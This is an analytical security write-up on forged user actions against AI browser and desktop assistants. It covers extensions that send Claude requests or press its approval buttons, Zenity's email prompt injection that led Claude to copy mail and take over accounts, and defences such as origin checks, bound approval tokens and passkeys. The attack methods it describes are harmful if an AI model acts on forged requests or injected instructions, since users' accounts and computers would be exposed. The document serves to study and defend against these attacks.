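Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer*, which introduced Claude's ability to use desktop programs, promised that Claude would always request permission before accessing new applications. Users also need the software to verify that the approval comes from them. In Forever Security's test, the software requested permission but accepted the answer from a page the attacker controlled.

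An approval protects the user only if she gives it somewhere the attacker cannot act. Both firms assumed much the same attacker, an extension with code running on claude.ai. That extension could send requests to both the side panel in version 1.0.70 and Dispatch, but it could press the approval button only in Dispatch. Asking for approval more often would not have helped Dispatch users, because the script would have approved those requests too.

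Dispatch sent a notification to the user's phone when Claude needed approval, but the user could also approve on the web page. Forever Security's script looked for an "Allow" button on that page every second, so it would usually have answered before the user picked up the phone. Because an attacker needs to reach only one of the places where a product accepts approvals, accepting them only on the phone might have been safer. A browser extension on a computer can't press a button on the phone.

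Whether a location is safe for the approval button also depends on the attacker. The side panel keeps out other extensions, but it would be much weaker against a malicious program already running on the computer, which might be able to control the mouse. A protected button doesn't help if the attacker can avoid the approval prompt altogether, as LayerX did by opening a second panel. Putting the button out of an attacker's reach also doesn't prevent approval fatigue.

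Users were unlikely to work out for themselves that Dispatch was exposed. Anthropic warned that instructions from a phone could trigger actions on the computer that were difficult or impossible to undo, and told users to make sure they trusted every app and service in the chain. It listed the desktop and mobile apps as requirements, so a careful reader would have thought about her phone and computer. She had no obvious reason to consider the website, let alone a shopping or grammar extension that could run on it.

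### Other computers and the end of Dispatch

Weizman argues that the attack could also spread from one computer to another, because Dispatch connects devices that share a Claude account. If someone had signed in to her personal account on both her home computer and her work laptop, a malicious extension on the home computer could run commands on the laptop. Forever Security described this attack but did not demonstrate it. According to The Hacker News, the firm has seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch enabled on its customers' work computers, but it reported no real attacks of any kind.

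The cross-device attack is still plausible, because Dispatch is meant to carry instructions between devices and the test had already shown that Claude Desktop would accept them from the website. Companies have particular reason to worry, since they may control which extensions employees install at work but not at home. Forever Security advised people to turn off cross-device Dispatch if they did not need it.

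Anthropic accepted the report as valid on 19 May but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found internally. It had given LayerX a similar answer in April. Dispatch users remained exposed to the problem in the meantime.

The researchers say Anthropic told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch and was aiming to do so by the end of that month. It missed that target. On 4 November Weizman published the finding and wrote that the flaw would remain exploitable until Dispatch was gone. On its help page, last updated a few days earlier, Anthropic still told existing users that they could "keep using it for now".

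Anthropic emailed Dispatch users about its shutdown on 30 November. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone* that the shutdown will begin on 7 December and proceed in stages. Januschewsky (2026), citing Anthropic's help page in *Claude Dispatch migrieren*, writes that each account gets seven days' notice, during which Dispatch works as usual. After that, users can no longer send it messages or pair a new phone, and it disappears from Claude Desktop and the web. They can still read old conversations in the phone app. As of 5 December, the shutdown had not begun.

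Shutting Dispatch down should close this route, since an extension can't send instructions to a service that no longer accepts them. The features that replace it may have the same problem. Januschewsky recommends three replacements: a new version of Claude's projects for working with files on the computer, Claude Code's Remote Control for programming, and Cowork in the cloud for everything else. Remote Control lets a user direct a programming session on her computer from her phone.

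Weizman says that Remote Control and Cowork sessions allow extensions to perform "the very same attack", because they too let the web direct an agent on the user's machine. He argues that a logged-in web session is "not, by itself, evidence that the user authorized a command". The argument is sound in principle, but Forever Security has not published a test of either feature and plans to cover them in a later post. The risk to people who switch to Remote Control depends largely on whether a script on claude.ai can press its approval buttons, not just send it requests.

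## Why resistance to malicious text does not stop a forged action

Every instruction Claude followed in the Dispatch test arrived as a message from its user. Training Claude to ignore instructions in web pages would have made no difference, because no web page gave it any. The same argument applies to forged user actions in general:

1. The assistant acts on what reaches it as the user's request.
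2. Defences against prompt injection judge content and proposed actions against that request.
3. A forged user action supplies the request.
4. The model receives nothing that marks the request as forged.
5. Better resistance to prompt injection therefore does not reduce the number of forged user actions that succeed.

Here, a forged action "succeeds" if it starts a task or grants an approval. A better model can still affect how much harm follows.

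The argument conflicts with a common way of describing these attacks, which explains why they can do damage but not how each attacker gets in. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups Manifold's forged click with three other attacks on AI agents from July 2026 and traces all four to the same flaw: people have given models access to their email, calendars and memory, along with the power to act. A company that saw only this flaw might expect one defence to cover all four attacks.

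### An illustration with 1,000 attempts

The table below shows a hypothetical comparison between 1,000 injection attempts that reach the model and 1,000 forged clicks. It applies Anthropic's published success rates to the injection attempts and assumes that the assistant's software accepts forged clicks in both years.

| | August 2025, pilot version with new safeguards | August 2026, Opus 5 with all safeguards | August 2026, Fable 5 with all safeguards |
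|---|---|---|---|
| Injection success rate | 11.2% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Successes in 1,000 injection attempts | 112 | 0 | 3 |
| Tasks started by 1,000 forged clicks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Successful injections fall from 112 to three or none. The real improvement is probably larger, because Anthropic used harder attacks in August 2026. Forged clicks stay at 1,000 because new training, scanners and action checks do not change the code that receives a click.

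The table does not show that forged clicks are more dangerous than prompt injection. A successful injection makes the assistant do something the attacker wants, whereas an accepted click only starts a task, which the user may still refuse to approve. An attacker can also email thousands of people with little effort, but needs code running on claude.ai to forge a click there. The figure of 1,000 could drop to zero as soon as the developer added a check for synthetic clicks, whichever model the assistant used.

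Injection rates are also easy to misread because they apply to attacks, not sessions, and most sessions presumably contain no attack. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026), for example, argues that a rate of 11.2% is unacceptable across thousands of daily sessions. It cites that figure nine days after Anthropic published much lower ones.

### Requests the model refuses or doubts

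An assistant usually acts on a request that appears to come from the user, but developers train models to refuse some harmful requests whoever makes them. In LayerX's tests of ClaudeBleed, Claude kept refusing to share an organisation's files with outsiders, even though the request appeared to come from the user.

A forged request therefore gets the attacker only what Claude would do for the real user. That still includes many harmful uses of an email account, because the same requests would be ordinary coming from its owner. For example, people ask assistants to summarise their messages and send the summary to someone.

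Refusal also depends on the model correctly identifying the action it is about to take. LayerX bypassed some of Claude's restrictions by giving a page's sharing button a harmless label about requesting feedback, then asking Claude to click it. The label contained no instruction for Claude to resist, and the request seemed to come from the user.

A model may also treat a request as suspicious, as Claude did with the unfamiliar software package in the Dispatch test. But the attacker was also writing the user's replies, and The Hacker News reports that one such follow-up message got Claude to go ahead. A model that kept refusing would have stopped this attack, but it would also have frustrated developers who really wanted an obscure package, since their messages would look much the same.

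Training a model to be suspicious of prompts helps least against Manifold's forged click, because Anthropic wrote the Gmail prompt for its own customers. A model that found this prompt suspicious would be wrong almost every time.

### What the action classifier can still catch

Anthropic says its action classifier checks both that each action is safe and that it matches the user's request. A forged request defeats only the second check. If an attacker forges a request for Claude to send the user's last five emails to a stranger, sending them matches that request.

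The safety check does not depend on who made the request. According to Anthropic's safety guidance, Claude goes ahead with actions it assesses as lower-risk and "blocks or stops for anything that looks ...". Deleting a whole mailbox might look unsafe even if the user seems to have asked for it, but opening the inbox would not.

It is hard to tell how much protection the safety check gives by itself. In the Claude Code study, the classifier would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic slipped into testers' sessions. But those commands presumably also had nothing to do with the testers' work, which gave the classifier a second reason to block them. It might block fewer if the user's messages appeared to ask for them.

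Anthropic's probes help even less at the start of a forged task, because they scan tool results and the forged request is not a tool result. They only become relevant once Claude opens a page or an email. CaMeL can't help at the start either, because it treats the request as genuine.

### How much the attacker controls and what the model can notice

Forged actions differ in how much of the request the attacker controls. ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed let the attacker write the whole request, while Manifold's attacker could only choose from a list of nine tasks. The list did not reduce the number of forged clicks that worked, but it limited the damage each one could do.

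The list may also have made the later classifier more useful. Even if a script chose a prompt about promotional email, the classifier could compare actions with that narrow request, and sharing a file from Google Drive would not match it. In ClaudeBleed, by contrast, the attacker could have written a prompt to share the file.

The model does sometimes receive a sign of forgery. In ClaudeBleed, LayerX's extension answered Claude's requests for confirmation by repeating the same short agreement. A person would be unlikely to answer that way, and a more observant model might have treated the repetition as a possible sign that no one was there.

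Such clues are weak because legitimate software also acts in the user's role. Scheduled prompts arrive in identical wording every day, and one instance of Claude can give another its instructions. Manifold's attack left no clue in the prompt. Malwarebytes compares ClaudeBleed to a fake remote control, and the comparison fits the forged click even better because the signal is the same whoever presses the button.

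These exceptions limit the argument but don't refute it. An assistant with good judgement can refuse some forged requests because they are harmful or strange. That ability is separate from resistance to hostile content, and neither helps much when the forged request is one the user might well have made.

### When the attacker cannot read the answer

Other extensions cannot read Claude's side panel, so an attacker who makes Claude summarise someone's inbox there learns nothing if Claude takes no other action.

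An attacker who can write the prompt can ask Claude to send information somewhere, as LayerX did in ClaudeBleed. If the attacker can use only nine fixed prompts, the attack is limited to whatever changes those tasks make to the user's accounts.

The panel and the website may have become less separate since then. When Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available in August 2026, it advertised that users could continue a browser conversation in the desktop, mobile and web apps. If panel conversations also appear on claude.ai, an extension that can read claude.ai might be able to read Claude's answers there. This is an inference from how the product works, and none of the researchers who attacked the panel demonstrated it.

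### A forged click followed by a hostile email

An attacker restricted to fixed tasks could also try to combine prompt injection with a forged click. The attacker would email hidden instructions to the victim, then forge the click that starts the Gmail task. Claude would read the inbox, and the hidden instructions might add what Anthropic's prompt lacks, such as where to send the results. This is an inference from separate findings, and neither Manifold nor LayerX demonstrated it.

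The security company Zenity has demonstrated a prompt injection attack on Claude in Chrome. A user asked Claude to summarise her inbox, which contained one malicious email. The email led Claude to misuse a tool that runs code in open web pages. The attackers copied the victim's Gmail, shared her entire Google Drive, and took over her Slack, X and Claude accounts, using a second copy of Claude to reset the passwords. According to Borah, the attack is part of PleaseFix, a group of flaws in five agentic browsers that researchers disclosed at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference.

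In the Zenity case, the user herself asked the assistant about her email. A forged click could replace her request, so the attacker would not have to wait for her to ask.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes between getting false information into an assistant's conversation, getting private data into it and sending data out to an attacker's server. False information alone might mislead the user. If the attacker can also send data out, they can steal the chat history, and if the assistant has tools that fetch private data, they can steal much more. In the combined attack, the forged click would bring the user's mail into the conversation, and the injection would have to send it to the attacker.

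A forged trigger would also let the attacker try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 26% chance of at least one success. The real figure would probably be lower, because a message that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason. The successful attacks on Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios. Each forged click also opens the side panel, which a user at her computer might notice.

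Better resistance to injection helps here, though it does not help against a forged click alone. The probes can flag the email, the model can ignore it, and the classifier can block an action unrelated to promotional mail. A check on the original click would also stop the attack before Claude opened the inbox.

LayerX came closest to demonstrating an attack that combines forgery with prompt injection. It sent a forged request and changed the text of a page at the same time, but the altered text only disguised a button and did not give Claude instructions.

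### Whether a malicious extension has already won

The most serious objection is that most of these attacks require a malicious extension in the victim's browser, and such an extension can already do a great deal of harm. On this view, the user was already compromised when she installed it, and what it does to her assistant adds little harm.

Some people who build and study browsers support the objection. Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* says that an extension's access to passwords or email is usually not a security bug if the user granted the necessary permission. The Chromium project, which develops the software underneath Chrome, Edge and many other browsers, expects users to install only extensions they trust. Unit 42 acknowledges that security researchers often find extension attacks uninteresting because the victim has to install something first, but thinks AI assistants have made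 these attacks more dangerous.

The answer depends on what the extension could already access. The table compares that access with what researchers gained, or could have gained, through the assistants they tested.

| What the extension could access | What it could do alone | What the assistant or its panel added |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai only | Read and change pages on claude.ai | Actions in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub through ClaudeBleed, or nine fixed tasks through the forged click |
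| Every website | Read and change any page the user opened, including her email | Little more on the web, but the ability to run a program on her computer through Dispatch |
| Gemini's site, with permission to change network traffic | Change Gemini's site in an ordinary tab | Local files, camera, microphone and screenshots through GlicJack |

The objection is strongest when the extension has access to every website and the attacker only wants the user's email. The extension could then read the mail without Claude, though going through Claude might save the attacker from writing separate code for each site.

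The objection is much weaker for an extension that can access only claude.ai. Its user agreed to let it see her conversations with Claude, perhaps to save or reformat them, but not to let it act in her Gmail account. Chromium treats it as a security bug if an extension can access data without the appropriate permission, though here the bug would be in Anthropic's extension rather than the browser.

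Chrome normally doesn't let even a powerful extension run programs on the computer. An extension with the "debugger" permission can automate any website, but Chromium's FAQ rules out using that permission to download and execute a program. Extensions can open programs in some approved ways, such as by communicating with an application the user has installed for that purpose, and Chromium may treat any other way as a security bug. Dispatch gave extensions another way to run programs without breaking any of the browser's rules.

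LayerX makes the attacker's task sound slightly easier than it was. It says its ClaudeBleed extension has no permissions and so is likely to pass review. But according to Chromium, the browser shows users the sites where a content script will run, just as it shows other site permissions. Someone installing such an extension should therefore see a warning that it can read and change their data on claude.ai. They might still accept it, especially if the extension was advertised as improving Claude.

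That warning also limits attackers who take over an existing extension. If an update asks for new permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees, so a hijacked extension can attack Claude without alerting the user only if it already has access to claude.ai. Many extensions have that access because they can access every site, as grammar checkers do, and an attacker who hijacks one of these gains the least from Claude's web access. The exception would be a popular tool made specifically for Claude, which an attacker could buy or hijack.

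The objection also doesn't cover attacks that need no extension. Any website could have used ShadowPrompt to send Claude a prompt as the user. Koi counted more than three million users of Claude's extension at the time. Lee and colleagues' attack started from a memory bug in the browser. It should be harder against an up-to-date browser, but Trail of Bits warns that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. Users of those browsers may be exposed even if they install every update the vendor offers.

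### How vendors rate these flaws

Vendors have often given these reports low priority, though not always because the attack required an extension. Anthropic closed the forged-click and Dispatch reports as duplicates, and Perplexity saw no security impact in CometJacking, which needed no extension.

Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* come closer to supporting low ratings in general. Under them, bypassing a requirement for a user gesture, such as a click, is a low-severity bug, and memory corruption that requires a specific extension is medium. But a bug that lets an attacker impersonate another site or read its data is high.

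The forged click has features of all three. It bypasses the need for a real click, requires an extension and can make an assistant read data from another site. An assessor could reasonably call it minor only by looking at the programming mistake and ignoring the consequences. The guidelines are for Chromium-based products and do not bind Anthropic, but they help explain how Manifold could rate the flaw high or critical when others might rank it near the bottom.

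The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored GlicJack 8.8 out of 10 for severity, The Hacker News reports, even though the attacker needed an extension that was already running. The related flaw in Edge, which gave control of the AI agent but no direct access to files or the camera, received only 4.2. The difference in access may partly explain the gap, but a score based on direct access can leave out what an agent can do with the user's accounts.

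Borah, who works for the security company Akto, argues for planning around that access instead of waiting for patches. Vendors can fix a bug, but the assistant keeps the authority that made the bug worth exploiting. Borah recommends keeping email, cloud accounts and source code out of the browser profiles that agents use. Akto sells products for this problem, but the advice is sound against both prompt injection and forged requests, since neither can make an assistant use a login it doesn't have. But following it removes much of the reason to use a browser assistant.

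### Malicious extensions in practice

The Hacker News reported no real attacks using either BragJack or Dispatch. This is a good reason not to treat the flaws as an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that nobody will use them. As Manifold warned, an assistant acting on a forged request can look like a user doing ordinary work. Criminals may also have had little reason to target assistants, because malicious extensions already make money in simpler ways.

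Recent cases show how many people such extensions can reach. *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, 2026) identified 319 extensions with 13.4 million users that hijacked searches, captured queries and collected referral payments from Yahoo and Bing. In *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, Zanki (2026) found a smaller but more harmful group that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. TechSpot (2026) reported 80,000 affected users in *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users*.

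Careful users can also end up with a malicious extension. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) notes that many malicious extensions passed the official stores' checks. It also cites cases in which attackers added malicious code to harmless extensions. One such campaign affected at least 3.2 million users, and a breach involving the company Cyberhaven affected extensions with 2.6 million users.

The share of extensions that are malicious is much harder to estimate. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) lists 341 known cases and says the Chrome Web Store has up to 180,000 extensions. That gives a share of about 0.2%, which is only a rough guide because the list includes only the cases that people had found. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by the company Cato, which judged 87 of the 551 extensions on its customers' networks (about 16%) to be malicious. The two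 figures differ by a factor of about 80, so neither is a reliable estimate of an ordinary user's risk.

Even the lower figure is not negligible, since a typical user has eight to twelve extensions. If each of ten extensions had a 0.2% chance of being malicious, about one user in fifty would have at least one malicious extension. Only some of those extensions could access an AI assistant's website, but such access may become more common. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* found that attackers were using interest in generative AI to spread their software, and they can easily justify requesting access to an assistant's site if their extension is advertised as improving that assistant. The malicious extension built for *Beware EviLLM* ran a content script on ChatGPT's page, much as these attacks on Claude require a script on claude.ai.

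Because the forged click requires an extension, it is reasonable to rank it below ShadowPrompt, which any website could have used. The flaw is still worth fixing, particularly where the assistant can reach accounts or a computer that the extension cannot.

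## Ways to check that the user really acted

Manifold proposed fixing the forged click with one line of code that ignores synthetic clicks. This is one of the weaker checks a developer can use. Stronger checks establish more about who acted and what they agreed to, but they interrupt the user more often or remove features.

### Checking isTrusted

The DOM standard governs how browsers deliver events to a page, including when they set an event's isTrusted flag to true. In a discussion of the standard, van Kesteren (2016) could find no simple rule for when browsers set the flag. They set it on nearly every event they dispatch themselves, even one that delivers a message from another page. The main exception is a click that a script makes with the standard click() method. The flag is therefore useful for checking clicks and key presses but not messages, since a forged message can arrive in a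 trusted event.

Chromium's developers argued over the flag before adding it. In *Intent to Implement and Ship*, Buchanan (2015) proposed it mainly for extensions that need to know whether an event came from the user or from a script on the page. Others objected that the name would mislead people, and Rick Byers suggested that "isNotDispatchedByScript" would be more accurate. On an ordinary page, all the site's scripts share one environment, so a hostile script can replace the function that registers listeners and pass them fake events with the flag set to any value.

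One participant asked about a malicious extension that clicks a "Purchase" button, a scenario close to what Manifold found eleven years later. Buchanan still thought the flag gave no security guarantee on ordinary pages, but considered it useful in isolated worlds, where other scripts can't tamper with the code that reads it.

This supports Manifold's fix. The code that listens for clicks on claude.ai is a content script, which Chrome runs in an isolated world by default. A check there would have stopped the six-line demonstration without affecting most users. The same check would have been less reliable for Dispatch, whose approval buttons belonged to the claude.ai page, because an extension can run code in that page's environment and interfere with the check.

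Accepting only trusted events would shut out some people. In *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script*, Daniel (2023) describes building an extension for controlling the browser without a mouse or keyboard. Its clicks counted as untrusted, so they usually had no effect. A Chromium developer suggested Chrome's debugger interface, which can produce trusted events, but Daniel found it unsuitable because it starts a debugging session and disrupts the page.

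An extension with the "debugger" permission could also produce a click that passes the isTrusted check through the debugger interface, though it could already automate Gmail directly and would gain little from using Claude. Claude in Chrome uses this permission for its own clicks, so a website probably can't rely on isTrusted to distinguish Claude's clicks from the user's. If an approval button is on a web page that Claude can operate, Claude might be misled into pressing it.

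Deception is harder to rule out. An extension that can change claude.ai can also change what the user sees there, for example by making the Gmail button look like something else. The user's click would be real, and the browser would mark it as trusted. The usual protection against clickjacking, which stops other sites from displaying a page, doesn't help when the hostile code is already inside the page. Manifold's one-line repair would stop a script from starting the task by itself, but not from tricking the user into starting it.

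### User activation

Browsers use a related check to stop a page from opening pop-ups or making a phone vibrate when nobody is using the page. WHATWG's *User interaction*, part of the HTML standard, calls this user activation. When the user clicks or presses a key, the browser records the time for that window. The page can then use certain features for a limited period, which the standard expects to be a few seconds at most. Only an event with isTrusted set to true can start this period.

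Some features use up the activation, so a page that has opened one pop-up needs another click before it can open a second. The browser clears the activation from every frame in the page at once. Otherwise, as WHATWG notes, a malicious site could nest many frames and use a single click several times.

An assistant could adopt both rules and start at most one task for each recent click. But activation belongs to a window, not to a particular button. If the user has just clicked in the message box on claude.ai, a forged click on the Gmail button a second later would pass. Someone chatting with Claude clicks and types often, so a rogue extension would rarely have to wait long. This check is weaker against Manifold's attack than isTrusted, which describes the individual click.

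The browser blogger Eric (2020) calls user activation a weak protection even for its original purpose. It sometimes grants a privilege the user didn't want to give and sometimes blocks an action she wanted. An assistant that took several seconds to prepare a task might have to ask her to click again.

### Checking who sent a message

Neither check helps when an attacker sends the assistant a message instead of faking a click, as in ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed. The extension then has to identify the sender. Chrome supplies details with each message, such as the sending extension's ID or the sending page's address. Google advises developers to always check that the sender is trusted.

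When a web page sends a message, these details identify the page but not which code on the page sent it. In *Externally connectable and sanitize senders*, Skenderovic (2026) asked why Chrome left the sender's ID blank on messages from a script belonging to the developer's own extension. Oliver Dunk, of Google's Chrome extensions team, explained that the script ran in the page's main world, alongside the site's code, where Chrome cannot tell the two apart. Dunk advised treating such messages as untrusted.

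LayerX's extension ran in the same place on claude.ai as Anthropic's code. Checking the sender's ID could not have distinguished the extension's messages from Anthropic's, because neither would have included a sender ID.

LayerX suggested accepting messages only from named extensions rather than from whole websites. That would have blocked its attack but also cut off claude.ai's own messages to Claude in Chrome. Another suggestion was for the page to sign its requests. If ordinary code on claude.ai can obtain a signature, a hostile script in the same environment probably can too, so the protection depends on where the signature comes from.

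The stricter panel-only rule that Lee and colleagues recommend requires each new task to come from the extension's own origin and from the exact address of its task panel. Checking the origin alone would also admit the extension's other pages, such as its options page, where a separate bug might let hostile code run. Both checks together let the assistant establish that the request came from the panel, which would stop ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed and the forged panel messages that Lee and colleagues demonstrated.

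The drawback is that nothing outside the panel can start a task, including a legitimate button on claude.ai. A reasonable compromise would let the button open the panel with the prompt filled in but not sent. The user would then read the prompt and press "Send" in the panel. This adds one click and would also protect the user from links that contain a prompt, as in CometJacking. Tasks started by a schedule or another program would need separate routes with their own checks.

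### Approvals outside the page

Operating systems faced a similar problem long before AI assistants, because one program can imitate another's windows. On Windows, ordinary programs can't intercept Ctrl+Alt+Delete, so the screen it opens belongs to the system. Security engineers call this kind of protected route between the user and the system a trusted path.

In 2012, Franziska Roesner and colleagues applied this idea to permissions in what they called user-driven access control. An app that needed the camera would display a camera button controlled by the operating system. The user took the picture and gave permission with the same press, so the system did not have to ask separately. The system had to prevent the app from disguising the button or faking the press.

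This works well when one press leads to one obvious action. It suits assistants less well because they choose many later steps themselves. Pressing a button labelled "Tidy my inbox" doesn't show whether the user would agree to delete a particular message. The assistant still has to ask about important steps, and it needs somewhere safe to ask.

Claude's side panel can be used to check that the user really acted, since web pages and other extensions can't press its buttons. But a panel is safe only if other extensions can't run code inside it. For example, the GlicJack flaw let an extension change the website displayed inside Chrome's Gemini panel.

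Even a safe panel can describe an action wrongly. In "Lies-in-the-Loop" attacks, hostile text tricks the user into approving a dangerous action, either by getting the assistant to write a misleading summary or by filling the approval box with harmless text that pushes the dangerous part out of sight. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval box designed to address these attacks.

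When the assistant is about to press a button, the software examines the button and its form, rather than the assistant's summary or the page's labels, to find where the data will go, who will receive it and which file or amount is involved. It shows these details on a card in the browser's own interface, outside the page, and blocks the action unless the user allows it. Immediately before acting, it checks that the page hasn't substituted a different action. In ClaudeBleed, LayerX relabelled a sharing button as a request for feedback. The card should show that such a button shares a file.

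Irshad and colleagues built the card into a working browser and tested it in 24 scenarios covering both attacks and legitimate tasks. Attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and none succeeded on any model with it. The assistant completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, and the card never wrongly blocked one.

In these tests, the attacker could control what the assistant read but could not alter the user's instruction. The card also traces whether each detail came from the user's request or from the page, and treats details from the page as riskier. A forged request would defeat this tracing, because the attacker's address would appear to come from the user. The card would still show the user the address, so she could refuse.

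The main drawback is another interruption for the user, and software that assesses risk poorly will interrupt too often. Irshad and colleagues describe Weng's similar design for programming agents, which bases its approval box on the actual command. It showed the box far more often than necessary.

### One approval for one email

Suppose the user asks her assistant to email an invoice to accounts@supplier.example. The software could bind her approval to that email as follows:

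1. The assistant proposes the email. Software outside the model stores the sending account, the recipient's full address, the subject, the text and the attachment.
2. The software computes a digest of the email, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a character of the text or swaps the file. It also picks a random number it has never used before and sets an expiry time two minutes away.
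3. It shows her the stored email in a protected panel.
4. She clicks "Allow", and the software uses a secret key to create a token from the account, the action, the digest, the random number and the expiry time.
5. Before sending, the software recomputes the digest from the email that is about to go out and checks it against the token. It then marks the random number as used and sends the email.

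The token can be written as:

token = HMAC(*k*, account, "send email", *d*, *n*, *t*)

Here *d* is the digest, *n* the random number and *t* the expiry time. HMAC is a standard way to compute a fingerprint that only someone with the key *k* can produce. The model and the web pages it visits never have the key.

The approval can't be used for anything else. If an attacker tries to send the same email again, the software rejects the request because *n* has already been used. Changing the recipient or adding a second file changes *d*, so the token no longer matches. After two minutes, the software rejects the token even if nobody has used it. A general "yes" in the conversation, like the one LayerX's extension kept sending, has none of these limits.

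In the last step, the software marks the number as used before sending the email, because otherwise two attempts at almost the same moment might both get through. The user may have to approve the email again if her connection fails, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with paying an invoice twice.

*Approval Laundering* (2026) proposes a token of this kind for programming agents. The token ties an approval to seven fields that together specify one tool call, and the server keeps the token instead of giving it to the agent. The pilot version for Claude Code issued a token for any request it received, without checking that a person had said yes. Its tokens therefore showed which action was marked as approved, but not whether the user had approved it.

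The first step is harder in a browser. A program that sends email through a tool call has to state the recipient and the text, so the software can store both. But a browser assistant may just click "Send", and the software has to work out from the page what that click will do. Websites vary widely, so the software won't always succeed. When it fails, the safe response is to refuse the action or warn the user that it can't confirm the details.

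### Passkeys and second devices

A passkey gives stronger evidence that the user acted than a click in a protected panel, which a malicious program on the computer might be able to fake. A passkey is a secret key, usually stored on a phone or computer, that the user unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The device then uses the key to sign a piece of data, and the service checks the signature without receiving the key.

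*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) combines a passkey with a single-use approval. A gateway that the agent can't reach stores the exact tool call and creates the approval card from it. The user's phone signs the digest of that call, and the gateway then runs only the stored version. An attacker who controls the conversation, or even the mouse, can't produce the signature without the phone.

*Approve What, Exactly?* also uses Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to prove the design's single-use and binding properties under three stated assumptions. Tamarin found the expected attacks on four other designs and on two deliberately flawed ones. This makes the proof more convincing, because Tamarin would also have found no attacks if the protocol model had been unable to reveal any.

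An ordinary passkey prompt is not enough to confirm that a user approved a specific action. The prompt typically names the website but doesn't describe the action. A user who expects to log in might unlock her passkey and unknowingly approve an email she has never seen. For high-risk actions, she needs to see the recipient and content on the device where she gives approval.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) extends the idea to the agent's own credentials. Agents often carry secrets that work for anyone who copies them and give access to far more than the task requires. The design keeps the agent's keys in hardware and limits each key to one service. It also lets a person approve individual actions from another device and records who authorised each one.

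It also includes "mandates", which a person signs in advance to limit what the agent may do. Mandates would suit scheduled tasks, where nobody is available to approve each step. For example, the user could sign a mandate that allows Claude to read her mail every morning but not to send any. A forged request to forward a message would then fall outside the mandate.

Passkeys take the most time of all these checks. The user needs her phone and a way to recover access if she loses it. If the recovery method accepts a click on claude.ai, an attacker can use that method instead of the passkey. If the assistant asked for a passkey before every action, the user would also start unlocking her phone out of habit. It makes more sense to require a passkey only for payments, sharing files with outsiders, running programs and changing the assistant's permissions.

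### Limits on authority

A developer or user can also limit what a forged request can do. These limits don't show who made the request, but they still help when a check fails.

Anthropic's nine-task list is one such limit. Google similarly recommends that extension developers not let a content script make the rest of the extension open arbitrary addresses or use arbitrary settings. A list works best when its tasks are harmless. A task that only opens a practice page needs little protection, but one that unsubscribes from mailing lists or changes sales records should also require evidence that the user asked for it.

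Permissions for individual websites also limit the damage. In Claude in Chrome, users can see which sites they have permanently allowed, revoke any of those permissions and review their permission history. Anthropic still requires approval for some actions on permanently allowed sites, including downloads. Organisations can use Anthropic's admin controls to list the sites Claude may or may not use. The same list applies to Claude in Chrome and Cowork's built-in browser.

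Site permissions are least useful on the sites where the assistant does most of its work. If the user has permanently allowed Claude to use Gmail so that it can sort her mail, a forged request to sort it would be allowed too.

The assistant should also never take its permission mode, or any other setting that gives it more freedom, from a web address. Claude's side panel took its permission mode this way in the version that The Hacker News examined. Turning on an autonomous mode can affect hundreds of later actions, so it should require at least as strong a check as approving one of them.

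Restricting other extensions removes many attackers. According to Android Enterprise Community, a forum for IT administrators, Chrome lets an administrator block all extensions except those on an approved list, and name websites that extensions may not read or change. Adding claude.ai to the protected sites should stop an ordinary extension from forging a click or pressing an approval button there. The administrator would presumably have to make an exception for Claude in Chrome, whose content script runs on that site.

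People without an administrator can get much of this protection by using Claude in a separate browser profile with no other extensions. Anthropic already recommends a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts, to keep private information out of Claude's screenshots. The user won't have her password manager or ad blocker in that profile unless she reinstalls them.

An update can still make an approved extension malicious. Google warns that anyone who takes over a developer's account could send malicious code to every user, and advises developers to protect their accounts with two-factor authentication, preferably a security key. Users have to rely on the developer to do this.

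### Which defences stop which attacks

The table covers cases where the developer applies each check correctly and the user has not turned off approvals. "Asks" means the attack can continue only if the user approves it, and "limits" means the attack can still happen but does less harm.

| Defence | Hidden instructions in content | Forged click on the vendor's site | Attacker's prompt sent as the user's | Forged approval on a web page | Real click obtained by deception |
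|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and content scanning | Reduces | No | Little | No | No |
| Action classifier | Reduces | Little | Catches some unsafe actions | Catches some unsafe actions | Little |
| Separating the planner from untrusted text, as in CaMeL | Stops added steps | No | No | No | No |
| isTrusted | No | Stops | No | Partly | No |
| User activation | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
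| Accepting requests and approvals only from the panel | No | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops if the click is outside the panel |
| Approval in a protected panel | Asks | Asks | Asks | Stops | Asks |
| Single-use approval | Limits | Limits | Limits | Stops reuse, but not a new forgery | Limits |
| Passkey on a phone that shows the action | Asks | Asks | Asks | Stops | Asks |
| Fixed task list | No | Limits | Stops | No | Limits |
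| Permissions for each website | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Keeping other extensions off the vendor's site | No | Stops extensions | Stops extensions, but not websites | Stops extensions | Little |

For a browser assistant, accepting requests only from the panel is probably the most worthwhile check, because it covers most forged actions and requires at most an extra click from the user. It does not protect against hidden instructions, so the assistant also needs the defences in the first rows. Action-bound approvals are worth adding for anything hard to undo, because they are the only checks here that directly address the difference between what the user saw and what the assistant does.

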